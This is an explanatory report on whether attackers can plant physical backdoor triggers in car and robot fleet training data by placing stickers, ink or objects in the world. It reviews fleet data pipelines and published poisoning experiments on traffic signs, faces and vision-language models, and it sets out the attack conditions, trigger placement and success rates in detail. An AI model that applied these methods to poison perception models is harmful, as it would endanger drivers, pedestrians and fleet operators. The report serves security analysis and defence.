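# Physical backdoor triggers in vehicle and robot fleet data: can an attacker poison training data by placing objects in the world?

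## What is a physical backdoor, and how do fleets turn recordings into training data?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present in its input. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A physical trigger is a real object, sticker or pattern in front of the camera, rather than an edit to a stored image file. Physical triggers matter for cars and robots because manufacturers now train perception and control models on recordings that customers' cars and working robots make on public roads, on pavements and inside buildings, where almost anybody can put up a sticker.

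### The sticker on the stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning of neural networks. It describes a classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) that identifies street signs well in most circumstances but classifies a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. A car that relied on this classifier might drive through a junction without stopping. Gu and colleagues also built such a classifier, using training images and labels they chose themselves.

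The attacker in their account is a dishonest contractor who trains a backdoored model $f$ for a customer and has two aims. First, $f$ must be accurate enough on the customer's held-back test images for the customer to accept it. Second, $f(x)$ must differ from $f^*(x)$ for every image $x$ that contains the trigger, where $f^*$ is the model that honest training would have produced. In a targeted attack the attacker also picks the wrong answer, here "speed limit"; in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do.

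Researchers measure the first aim by clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. They measure the second by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 200 photographs show stop signs with the sticker and the classifier labels 180 of them "speed limit", the attack success rate is 90%.

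A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has planted or altered to create the backdoor, and the poisoning rate is the share of such samples in the training data. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 images of signs, 2,000 of which show stop signs, and 100 of those 2,000 show the attacker's sticker on the sign. The poisoning rate is 0.1% of the whole set but 5% of the stop-sign images, so a reported rate is ambiguous unless its denominator is given.

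The model learns the backdoor through ordinary training, which adjusts its internal weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If nearly every training image that contains the sticker is labeled "speed limit", the sticker is a good predictor of that label, and the model can lower its error by relying on it. The attacker is trying to create a spurious correlation, a link between cue and label that holds in the training data but not in the world at large. Models often learn such links by accident.

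### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

A sticker can also fool a sign classifier that nobody has tampered with. Such an attack uses an adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker has modified, at the time of use, so that an already trained model gets it wrong. The attacker works out a pattern that exploits the model's weaknesses, prints it and sticks it on the sign. Gu and colleagues compared backdoors with an attack of this kind on stop signs, and pointed out that its pattern depends on the network's weaknesses, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, including one that nobody would notice.

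Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data. The attacker has to act once before training and again after deployment, with a wait of unknown length in between, whereas someone who can reach a stop sign could try an adversarial sticker immediately.

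The distinction also affects how to interpret an experiment. If a model misreads a sign with a sticker on it, the sticker may have caused the error without any poisoning, as dirt or a shadow might. Only a comparison with a model trained without the poisoned samples can show that they caused the behaviour.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned samples have wrong labels. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with the sticker is labeled "speed limit", which directly links the sticker to the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so the attacker has to create the link another way. The attacker could put the sticker on real speed limit signs, let the model associate the two, and later move the sticker to a stop sign. However, a speed limit sign is already recognizable, so the model hardly needs the sticker to classify it correctly.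 Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, though they consider the assumption about the attacker more realistic.

Neither term specifies whether the attacker had access to the stored data. Editing pixels in stored files while leaving the labels correct is a clean-label attack, but it still requires that access. Someone who only puts up stickers doesn't need it, and might still benefit if the developer's software mislabels the images.

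### What happens to a recording from a car

BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* is one of the fuller public accounts of a vehicle data pipeline. BMW set collection from customers' cars to start in Germany on 1 April 2026, and later in the rest of the European Economic Area. Only the iX3, i3, 7 Series and X5 with a recent operating system take part, and only if the driver has consented.

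The exterior cameras film the surroundings, and the car continuously overwrites the footage. It saves a sequence of at most 120 seconds only when a defined event occurs. The recording also includes radar and ultrasound readings, speed, steering angle, brake pedal position, weather, light, time and GPS position.

An upload rule is the condition under which a vehicle sends a recording to the developer. (Engineers often call this a trigger, and BMW uses the term "trigger event", but it is unrelated to a backdoor trigger.) BMW's examples include a warning or intervention by the emergency brake system, a near miss, and an obstacle on the road such as a lost object or a wild animal. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* describes similar rules. Automatic emergency braking, full braking by the driver and sudden evasive manoeuvres can all start a transmission, and the cars do not transmit continuously.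 According to Škoda's *Learning from data*, the group scheduled the rollout to start with Volkswagen's passenger cars in January 2026, followed by its other brands.

A developer can write such rules in software and have the vehicle check them on board. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes a design in which a language model generates the rules. One program keeps an up-to-date record of the vehicle's signals, and another tests each rule's logical condition against that record when relevant new data arrive, up to a maximum frequency. An outsider would ordinarily not know which rules are active in a passing car or when the developer last changed them.

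Upload rules like BMW's or Volkswagen's are a serious obstacle for the sticker on the stop sign, because a car that slows down normally and stops doesn't trigger an upload. Thousands of cars could drive past the sticker without sending the developer an image of it, unless something else at the junction, such as a cyclist who appears suddenly, triggers a recording in which the sign is visible. Images of an object lying in the road are more likely to reach the developer.

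The next step is anonymisation, which BMW begins inside the car. Software masks faces and licence plates as far as technically possible before transmission, and the company deletes the vehicle identification number shortly after the recording arrives. Masking might therefore hide a trigger on a face or licence plate, but a sticker on a road sign should remain visible. The recording keeps its GPS position, so an investigator who found a suspicious sticker in the data could locate the street.

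The developer then selects which recordings to use. BMW uses the GPS data partly to avoid duplicate recordings of the same place, because it wants as many different traffic environments as possible. This hinders an attacker who puts one sticker on one sign and relies on many cars recording it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a stricter selection process for a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The developers label only clips that contain an explicit driving decision, find them with fixed rules, and balance the number of clips per scenario. When the car reacts to something, such as a vehicle braking ahead, the decisive frame they choose is typically about half a second before the car changes its behaviour.

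Fleet cars send back so much data that people can inspect only a small part of it, so more of the work falls to software. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that Tesla had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026, and that Waymo used a "critic" model to pick out poor driving from over 100 million autonomous miles. The paper lists automated selection by vision-language models (models that process images together with text), annotation, and automated checks of annotation quality among the usual stages of a driving pipeline.

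Labelling pairs each recording with the answer the model should learn. Human annotators may draw a box around a sign and name it. In auto-labelling, software does this, often using a larger model with access to the whole recording and several sensors. Auto-labelling can also introduce mistakes. In its notice, BMW mentions categories such as "person", "passenger car" and "lorry" but does not say whether people or software assign the final labels.

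Unlike a model that learns to name objects, a model that learns to drive gets part of its training target from the recording itself. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the model sees two seconds of history and has to predict the car's path over the next six seconds, so the target is the path the car took. This changes the attacker's problem, because if drivers stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it, the model learns to stop there from every such recording. An annotator who mislabeled the sign would not change the recorded path.

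After training, the developer validates the model by testing it on data kept out of training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, describes an evaluation set collected under conditions absent from the training data. Such a set works well for catching a model that has only memorised its training data, but it helps against a backdoor only if it includes the trigger or something very like it.

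### What happens to a recording from a robot

Robot fleets also record public space. Serve Robotics' pavement delivery robots collect video, audio and location data, and the company lists training AI models among its purposes, according to its *Privacy Notice* (2026). NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*, a supplier's case study best read as promotion, puts Serve's collection at about 1 million miles of data a month. These documents show that the robots' footage can end up in training, but they give little detail about the steps between recording and training.

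The steps are easier to see in a smaller system. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a single robot spent two weeks taking stock of the books in a university's East Asia Library. A camera on its arm photographed the shelves, and a vision-language model read the titles and call numbers in each picture, guided by a list of candidate books from the library catalogue. Software compared each reading with the catalogue, checking both the spelling and the order of the books, and discarded every picture whose match fell below a threshold. The researchers trained the vision-language model on the remaining pictures and their labels, without human annotation. Training on what the robot happened to film raised the model's accuracy at identifying books from 32.0% to 71.8%.

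The researchers could check the labels independently against the catalogue, but no comparable list exists for most things on a street. In each round, they added to the same dataset and retrained the original model on all of it, so a poisoned sample that passed the check once would be used again in every later round. The datasets were also small, from 487 to 5,019 images, so five pictures of a planted object would make up about 1% of the smallest and 0.1% of the largest.

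Robots that handle objects may learn from their own attempts. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) starts from a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The developers first train the model on data that people collected, then run it on a fleet, mix the new recordings with the old ones, update the model and send it back to the robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots. People still label the outcome of each attempt, and the researchers test each policy on two robots that collected none of the data. These labels describe a whole attempt rather than an object in the picture. To exploit them, an attacker would have to make the planted object coincide with particular movements or outcomes.

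### Who the attacker is

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attackers by whether they have physical, remote or privileged access. Attackers with physical access can manipulate objects around the vehicle or interfere with its exposed sensors. Those with remote access can manipulate data and signals in transit, and those with privileged access can change stored data, software or the model. For poisoning through a fleet, it is useful to sort attackers slightly differently, by what they can change before training.

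A scene-only attacker can influence the fleet's recordings only by changing the physical scene, such as by putting a sticker on a stop sign, leaving an object in the road or painting a pattern on a wall. The attacker cannot edit a recording, choose its label or see whether the developer kept it.

A data-access attacker can add or edit training samples, and usually their labels, for example by breaking into a storage system or supplying data to the developer from outside. This attacker bypasses the upload and selection process, so they can insert 500 images of stop signs with stickers, all labelled "speed limit", and know that the images are in the training data.

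A malicious insider works for the developer or one of its contractors, and may be able to alter the training code, the validation set or the finished model as well as the data. The dishonest contractor described by Gu and colleagues is an example. Even where access is restricted, the people able to do this can include more than one company's staff. BMW, for instance, limits access to authorised persons but may share recordings with development partners, suppliers and, in individual cases, other manufacturers.

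This report is about the scene-only attacker. Most published experiments, including many that photograph real objects as triggers, assume a data-access attacker, because the researchers assemble the training set and assign the labels themselves. These experiments show that a model can learn a physical trigger once the samples are in the training set, but not whether a scene-only attacker could get them there.

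### What has to go right for the attacker

For a scene-only attack to work, six conditions must all hold.

1. A vehicle or robot in the fleet records the object. It has to pass with its cameras running, near enough and at an angle from which the trigger is visible.

2. The developer keeps the recording. It must satisfy an upload rule that the attacker does not know, survive masking, and get through selection, including any removal of duplicates.

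3. The label serves the attacker. Either the pipeline supplies a useful wrong label by mistake, or the attacker arranges the scene so that a correct label, or the driver's recorded reaction, creates the wanted link.

4. The model learns the link. There must be enough poisoned samples, they must agree with each other, and the trigger must remain recognisable at different distances and in different light. Recordings of the same sticker with an unhelpful label count against the attacker.

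5. Validation misses the backdoor. This is easy if the trigger never appears in the validation data. If it does appear there with a correct label, the developer has a chance to notice the error. If the same faulty process labelled both sets, however, the validation label may be wrong too, and the developer's test would then score the backdoored answer as correct.

6. The attacker can show the trigger again, to a vehicle or robot that runs a model from the poisoned training. TrojAI, a software project for research on backdoors, allows for an alternative, a trigger that occurs naturally but only at times when the attacker knows what the model should do.

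Some of these conditions conflict. TrojAI stresses that an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation, since otherwise the backdoor activates during tests or daily use and is discovered. A data-access attacker can keep the trigger rare and still have plenty of poisoned samples, because the samples are only files. A scene-only attacker has to put real stickers on real signs to get those samples, and any sticker left up after training may make a car misread the sign before the attacker wants it to.

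## Do everyday objects work as triggers when the attacker also sets the labels?

Everyday objects usually work as triggers when the attacker also sets the labels. Researchers have turned stickers, sunglasses, scarves and temporary tattoos into triggers that succeed more than 90% of the time, while the model handles ordinary images almost as well as before. The object has to sit in a part of the image the model relies on, and the attacker has to supply enough mislabelled examples.

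All of these experiments assume the attacker has access to the training data. Most also tested whether a real object activates the backdoor after training.

### Stickers on traffic signs

Gu and colleagues used a public set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their model was a Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. As triggers, they tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign.

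The researchers added the stickers to the training images with software. For each image they poisoned, they used the box marking the sign's position to scale the sticker, pasted it in and changed the label. The dataset did not record the angle of each sign, so they could not tilt the sticker to match a sign seen from the side.

On test images edited in the same way, the poisoned detectors classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. With the bomb trigger, accuracy fell more sharply on clean speed-limit signs, the class that the attack targeted, from 88.3% to 76.3%. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop.

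The sticker itself caused only a small part of the errors. Gu and colleagues tested both the poisoned and unpoisoned detectors on signs with the yellow square, in another version of the attack where any wrong answer counted as a success. The unpoisoned detector's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the poisoned detector's fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. They also found three groups of neurons in the poisoned network that became active only when the square was present, so the network had learned to detect the sticker as a separate feature.

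The trigger still caused extra errors after later training on clean data, although far fewer than before. The researchers retrained the backdoored US model's classification layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, while a comparable model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

The researchers used a real sticker only once, at test time. They put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the model's confidence score for one image, not an attack success rate. The researchers did not report how the detector trained on clean data classified the same photograph.

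In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a sign trigger on many more real photographs. Their trigger is a heart drawn in fluorescent ink, which is invisible in ordinary light and turns red under an ultraviolet lamp. They photographed the glowing ink in different conditions, generated intermediate versions with video-interpolation software, and digitally pasted the results onto training images from two public traffic-sign datasets. They also set the labels, and assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model for others to download.

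Yuan and colleagues trained models to miss a sign, to detect a stop sign on a blank board, or to mistake other signs for stop signs. They tested the models on 104 photographs of real signs, taken from five metres away with the ink lit up. Across two detectors and two vision-language models, the attack success rate was never below 94.23%, or 98 of the 104 photographs. Performance on clean images hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a single Post-it provides that a model trained on edited images will respond to a real trigger, although they tested the recognition models on their own and not in a working car.

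They give no poisoning rate for these results. In a side experiment on one of the vision-language models, the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time once more than 4% of the samples were poisoned.

The ink also lets the attacker choose when to trigger the attack, since it does nothing until someone switches on the lamp, whereas a sticker affects every car that passes. This is a drawback for a scene-only attacker, because the lamp would also have to be on whenever a fleet car recorded the sign for training. Otherwise the recording would show an ordinary sign.

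### Real objects on faces

The best evidence from training on real photographs comes from face recognition, where volunteers can wear the trigger. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who wants anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses to be recognised as a chosen employee. The attacker can add a few mislabelled images to the training data but doesn't know the model or the rest of the data.

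The dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, an average of roughly 470 each. With a pair of glasses digitally pasted onto faces, 57 poisoned samples were enough for an attack success rate of about 90%. Those samples were less than 0.01% of the dataset, but all 57 were labeled with the same person's name. For a typical target, they would make up about a tenth of the images with that name.

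Real glasses were less reliable. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs, sunglasses and reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs. To test the attack on one person, they trained on photographs of the other four, so the training data did not include the test face. The attacker had to add edited images as well as the real photographs. With the sunglasses, the attack worked every time for two of the five people after 40 poisoned samples, 20 real and 20 edited. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs after 200. The reading glasses were harder to use, but with 80 samples they worked on at least one in five photographs of each person.

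In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a much larger test with real photographs. They took 3,205 pictures of 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the pictures, and in the other 2,670 they wore one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary tattoo, a filled-in one, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. The researchers then labelled some of the pictures showing a given object with one target person's name, and repeated the experiment with each volunteer as the target.

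Training on such a set minimises the sum of two kinds of error:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\ell$ is the error on one image. The first sum covers the $n$ clean images $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. The second covers the $m$ poisoned images $x'_j$, which all have the target label $y_t$. The poisoning rate is $m/(n+m)$. With very few poisoned images, the second sum is small, so failing to fit them adds little to the total error.

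With 25% of the whole training set poisoned, six of the seven objects worked well. The researchers tested these six on three model architectures, and the success rate was 94–100% in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was white tape on one architecture, at 81%. They concluded that an attacker needs to control 15–25% of the training data. Clean accuracy was 99–100% without a backdoor but fell to 90–94% in eight of the 18 combinations, which is too large a drop to call negligible, as the researchers do.

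Success rates may have been higher than in the earlier glasses experiment partly because the test faces were familiar. Wenger and colleagues poisoned pictures of all ten volunteers and tested on other pictures of the same people wearing the same objects, so their results don't show how well the bandana would work on a stranger. The bandana also had a 95% success rate on video filmed in a new setting, but again with volunteers from the dataset. The triggers mostly still worked under artificial blur, compression and noise.

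A smaller experiment used ordinary objects, which are closer to what a robot might see. The researchers put a yellow smiley sticker on things such as mugs, backpacks and laptops, and photographed 40 examples in each of nine categories. Both success rate and clean accuracy settled at around 90% once the poisoning rate passed 5%. However, the researchers took the pictures with the sticker themselves, while the clean ones came from ImageNet, a public image collection. The model could have learned to recognise the researchers' style of photograph as well as the sticker.

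Wenger and colleagues also tested whether edited training images can replace real ones. They pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto clean photographs, trained models on the edited images, and tested them on people wearing the real objects. The real objects activated the backdoor about as often as pasted ones did. This suggests that editing the training images did not make the traffic-sign results unrealistic, so those results are better evidence about real stickers. But sunglasses and bandanas cover much of the face, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with small stickers. Chen and colleagues, who used unfamiliar faces and far fewer poisoned samples, did need some real photographs.

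### Why the earrings failed

Earrings were the only object that did not work properly. At the same 25% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 69% of the time on one architecture and 58% on another. On the third it succeeded 85% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 63%, so the model would have failed an ordinary test.

Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings worked less well because of their position. Size was not the explanation, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. The researchers examined which parts of the image most influenced the model's decision. Even in the model trained on earrings, these were facial features, and the earrings, which hung at the edge, had little influence.

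The researchers then moved the objects digitally and retrained the models, and the success rates changed with the objects' positions. On one architecture, moving the earrings from their usual place to the middle of the face raised their success rate from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses from the eyes to the neck lowered their rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana to the neck lowered its rate from 98% to 72%.

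A poorly positioned trigger also lowers accuracy on clean photographs. If the model cannot use the earrings to reduce its error on the poisoned images during training, it can still link the target's name to other features in those images, such as the shape of a nose or jaw. It then gives the target's name to people who wear no earrings. The researchers found this pattern in the clean photographs that the models misclassified, many of which had been assigned to the target.

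This is less certain to apply to a model trained from scratch, because the researchers retrained only the last two layers of existing face-recognition models. The earlier layers had already learned to respond mainly to faces. A model that could adjust all its layers might learn to respond to earrings.

For a traffic sign, the equivalent of the middle of the face is probably the sign itself. A detector like the one Gu and colleagues used classifies the region it proposes around the sign, so a sticker inside that region is likely to affect the classification more than an object on the ground beside the pole. A driving model that processes the whole scene might respond to either.

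The trigger's position within the whole image can matter as well. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied a detector built on a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to each other. They pasted a square pattern into the top-left corner of the training images and changed the label of every object in those images to "person". When they tried the pattern in 144 positions across the image, the average success rate was about 4%, whatever the pattern's size. Within a small area around the original corner, the average success rate ranged from 12.8% for the smallest pattern to 51.3% for the largest. Changing the pattern's size after training also made the backdoor less reliable.

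To get round this, Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug from several angles and pasted it into the training images at many sizes and positions. As with the fluorescent ink, the photographs of the trigger were real, but the attacker edited the training images and changed their labels. A scene-only attacker would get this variety without editing, because a car driving past a sticker films it at many sizes and in many parts of the frame.

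### Control over only part of the data

In the main face experiment, the attacker could poison pictures of everyone in the dataset. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, such as a dishonest crowdworker, who supplies only some of the data. They combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from another dataset, so the model had to tell 75 people apart. The attacker contributed only the volunteers' pictures and labelled a quarter of them as one of the public figures.

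Sunglasses still worked every time, the two tattoos and the bandana worked 97–99% of the time, and the dots worked 85% of the time. White tape fell to 68%. The 25% is a share of the attacker's own pictures, so the share of the whole training set was lower. In further tests with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and the bandana still worked more than 95% of the time.

This makes the experiment more like a fleet, where an outsider could influence only a small part of the data the developer collects. But even the weaker attacker could choose the labels, which an attacker who can only place objects in the scene cannot do.

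### Objects that were already in the photographs

Building a dataset of real triggers by hand is slow and limits researchers to the objects they own. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) instead looked for triggers in existing public photographs, many of which contain more than one object. If a set includes enough pictures of guitars, umbrellas and motorcycles in which someone also wears jeans, a researcher can give all those pictures the same wrong label and make jeans the trigger.

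The search starts with a graph in which each kind of object is a point, and a line between two points records how many photographs contain both. A good trigger often appears with many other objects. The researchers then choose a group of objects that appear with the trigger but rarely with each other. If jeans were the trigger and guitars and umbrellas often shared a photograph, the model might link the wrong label to the umbrella instead of the jeans. Finally, the researchers collect clean pictures without the trigger and relabel the pictures with it.

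This produced many usable combinations in two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images. Triggers included jeans, chairs, wheels, doormats and chain-link fences. In the main test on Open Images, with 20% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate averaged 68% across three triggers. Clean accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. When the researchers skipped the step that separates overlapping objects, the success rate fell to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%.

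The researchers describe the resulting models as equivalent in behaviour to those trained on hand-made datasets, but a success rate of 68% is well below the results for sunglasses or bandanas. This may be partly because the triggers vary more. Every volunteer in the face experiment wore the same kind of bandana, while "jeans" covers many garments, some of which may be barely visible at the edge of a picture.

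Of these experiments, this one used training images most like those a fleet might collect. Nobody placed the objects for the experiment or edited the images, and the backdoor came entirely from the changed labels. But the training set left out correctly labelled images containing the trigger. A fleet would probably have such images, and many of them if the trigger were as common as a chair or a chain-link fence. Each would weaken the link between the trigger and the wrong label.

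### Objects that resemble the trigger

When the trigger is a real object, similar-looking objects can also set off the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed people in 26 ordinary accessories, such as scarves, hats, masks and headbands. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. A developer would probably notice if a face-recognition system gave many people in hats the same name.

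The sunglasses backdoor was much more selective, with an average activation rate of 20% across the same accessories. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which taught the model that glasses in general do not indicate the target. When the researchers removed these volunteers and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

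An attacker can deliberately reduce accidental activation by including similar objects with correct labels in the training data. Adding correctly labelled pictures of people in other bandanas made accidental activation much less frequent, but did not eliminate it. Fleet data might have the same effect without any effort by the attacker, because street recordings contain many ordinary stickers on correctly labelled signs. These would help a model distinguish ordinary stickers from the attacker's and make the backdoor harder to notice.

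### The results side by side

These success rates are only loosely comparable, because some were measured on edited test images and others on photographs of real objects, and the poisoning rates have different denominators.

| Study and trigger | Training images | Who set the labels | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues: sticker on a stop sign | Edited | Researchers | Not given for signs | 90.3–94.2% on edited images; one real photograph also misread |
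| Chen and colleagues: pasted glasses | Edited | Researchers | 57 samples, under 0.01% of the whole set | About 90% on edited images |
| Chen and colleagues: real glasses | Real and edited | Researchers | Up to 200 samples, about 0.03% of the whole set | Varied widely by person; up to 100% |
| Wenger and colleagues: six objects on faces | Real | Researchers | 25% of the whole set | 94–100%, with one exception at 81% |
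| Wenger and colleagues: earrings | Real | Researchers | 25% of the whole set | 58–85% |
| Wenger and colleagues: six objects, control of 10 of 75 people | Real | Researchers | 25% of the attacker's own images | 68–100% |
| Wenger and colleagues: objects in public photographs | Real | Researchers | 20% of the whole set | 68% on average |
| Yuan and colleagues: fluorescent ink on signs | Edited, using photographs of real ink | Researchers | Not given for the main results | 94.23–100% on real photographs |

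## Can an attacker who changes only the scene plant a backdoor when the labels are correct?

An attacker who changes only the scene can sometimes plant a backdoor when the labels are correct, but so far only in favourable conditions. In a driving simulator, researchers misled a traffic-light classifier by changing only the billboards near the lights. Another group trained face-recognition models on correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses. Many attempts failed completely, and success depended on which people and which model they used. Neither experiment involved a working fleet.

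An attacker who changes only the scene has to leave the labelling to the developer. If the developer labels the data correctly, a yield sign with a sticker on it enters the training set as a yield sign.

### Why correct labels get in the attacker's way

Suppose an attacker wants cars to mistake stop signs for yield signs whenever a certain sticker is present. If the training data include 100 photographs of stop signs with the sticker, all labelled "yield", only the sticker explains the label, so the model learns to rely on it. If the photographs instead show real yield signs with the sticker, the sign's shape already explains the label, so the model learns little from the sticker.

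The difference can be large, as in this example with invented numbers. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the labelled answer. If the model gives "yield" a probability of 0.02 for a stop sign mislabelled "yield", the loss is 3.9, and learning the sticker can remove nearly all of it. If the model already gives "yield" a probability of 0.99 for a real yield sign, the loss is only 0.01. Using the sticker to raise that probability to 0.999 lowers the loss by about 0.009, less than 1/400 of the reduction for the mislabelled sign.

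The trigger may also fail when the attacker tries to use it. In the mislabelled photographs, the sticker and the sign's shape indicate different answers, and the model is trained to follow the sticker. Correctly labelled yield signs contain no such conflict, so the model could learn that the sticker is some evidence for "yield" and still read a stop sign with the sticker correctly, because the shape and text are stronger evidence.

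In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) restricted the standard attack of Gu and colleagues to images that already belonged to the target class. They pasted a small black-and-white pattern into a corner of each poisoned image and left the labels unchanged. Even when they poisoned 25% of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the classes they tried.

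*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compares wrong and correct labels directly by poisoning 25 images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The goal was to make the model classify any image containing the trigger as a bird. A plain pasted trigger succeeded 88.12% of the time when the 25 images showed other things and were wrongly labelled "bird", and 2.60% of the time when they showed real birds and were correctly labelled. The 25 images made up 0.05% of the whole set and, in the correctly labelled version, 0.5% of the bird images.

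An attacker can make up for correct labels by poisoning more samples, but only at a very high rate. Zeng and colleagues found that plain triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time once about 70% of the target class contained them. By then the model's accuracy on clean images of that class had fallen from 94% to around 85%, because it had come to depend on the trigger. A developer could notice this drop by comparing accuracy between classes. Similarly, if an attacker managed to put stickers on most of the yield signs in a training set, the model would get worse at recognising ordinary ones.

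Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) argue in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that the trigger should be a sufficient condition for the target class, so that it can override other evidence, but not a necessary one. They came closer to this with German traffic signs, using about 1,000 training images for each of 16 types of sign. They added a faint pattern of waves across the whole image to 20% of the images of the target sign. The network learned to respond to the waves and still classified more than 95% of clean images correctly in every class.

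However, the attack often needed stronger waves at test time than in training, and it worked best on signs that already looked like the target. When the target was the 50 km/h limit, other speed-limit signs were generally easier to convert than other kinds of sign. Barni and colleagues also averaged their success rates for signs over the seven most successfully attacked types, so the rates overstate how well the attack works on a sign chosen in advance. An attacker who changes only the scene could not use this method, because they cannot lay a regular pattern over everything a passing camera sees.

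### Billboards beside traffic lights

The closest direct test of a scene-only attack is a 2020 experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It used a small neural network that classified traffic lights for an autonomous car. The network had already learned the task in one simulated city and was being retrained on images from another, as a developer might do when a car starts operating in a new place.

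During the retraining, billboards near the traffic lights showed a different animal for each colour of light. The researchers altered neither the lights nor the labels, so every training image was labelled correctly. Afterwards, they changed which animal appeared with each colour. The network's accuracy fell further as the number of affected lights rose.

| Lights with billboards, out of 37 | Accuracy |
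|---|---|
| None | 98.25% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 18 | 62% |
| 37 | 33.89% |

Placing billboards at three lights, about 8% of the total, lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. Increasing the number from nine to 18 lowered it by only two more points, but going from 18 to all 37 lowered it by another 28. One plausible reason is that, as long as some lights had no billboard, the retraining images still included cases where the network had to use the lamp. Once every light had one, the network could lower its training error by using the animals alone.

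This is good evidence that a change to the scene can implant a false association without any wrong labels. The animals never conflicted with the lights in the training data, yet they often outweighed the lights when the two conflicted later. But an attacker who wants cars to drive through red lights needs the network to report "green" at a red light. The accuracy figures don't measure how often that would happen, because they count every wrong answer equally.

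The conditions also favoured the attacker. The images were computer-generated, the network was small, and the retraining used only local data. The area had 37 lights, so an attacker could plausibly cover a large share of them. A developer that pools recordings from many cities would dilute the attacker's images.

Synchronising the billboards with the traffic lights is difficult. A traffic light shows each of its colours in turn from the same pole, so a fixed poster beside it would appear with all of them, and the network would not learn to associate it with any one colour. The attacker needs a display that changes at the same moment as the light and keeps working for as long as the fleet is recording. Road signs are simpler because a yield sign doesn't change, so an ordinary sticker is enough to create a consistent pairing.

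### Sunglasses on correctly labelled faces

The best test with real objects was much less favourable to the attacker. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) photographed ten volunteers with and without various accessories, producing 21,238 images. Most of the paper is about attacks that edit stored files, but a simple baseline, called "Naive", adds real photographs of one person (the target) wearing sunglasses to the training set under that person's own name. They then tested whether the model would give the target's name to a different person (the source) who put on the sunglasses.

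Nobody edited an image or changed a label in the Naive attack. Its one advantage over a real scene-only attack is that the researchers could make sure their photographs reached the training set.

They tested five randomly chosen pairs of people, poisoning 5% and then 10% of the target's images. For four of the pairs, the attack success rate averaged 0% over ten runs at both poisoning levels. For the fifth pair, it was 35.0% with 5% of the images poisoned and 81.5% with 10%. Sunglasses were among the most reliable triggers in the experiments of Wenger and colleagues, where the researchers set the labels, so they were a reasonable choice of trigger.

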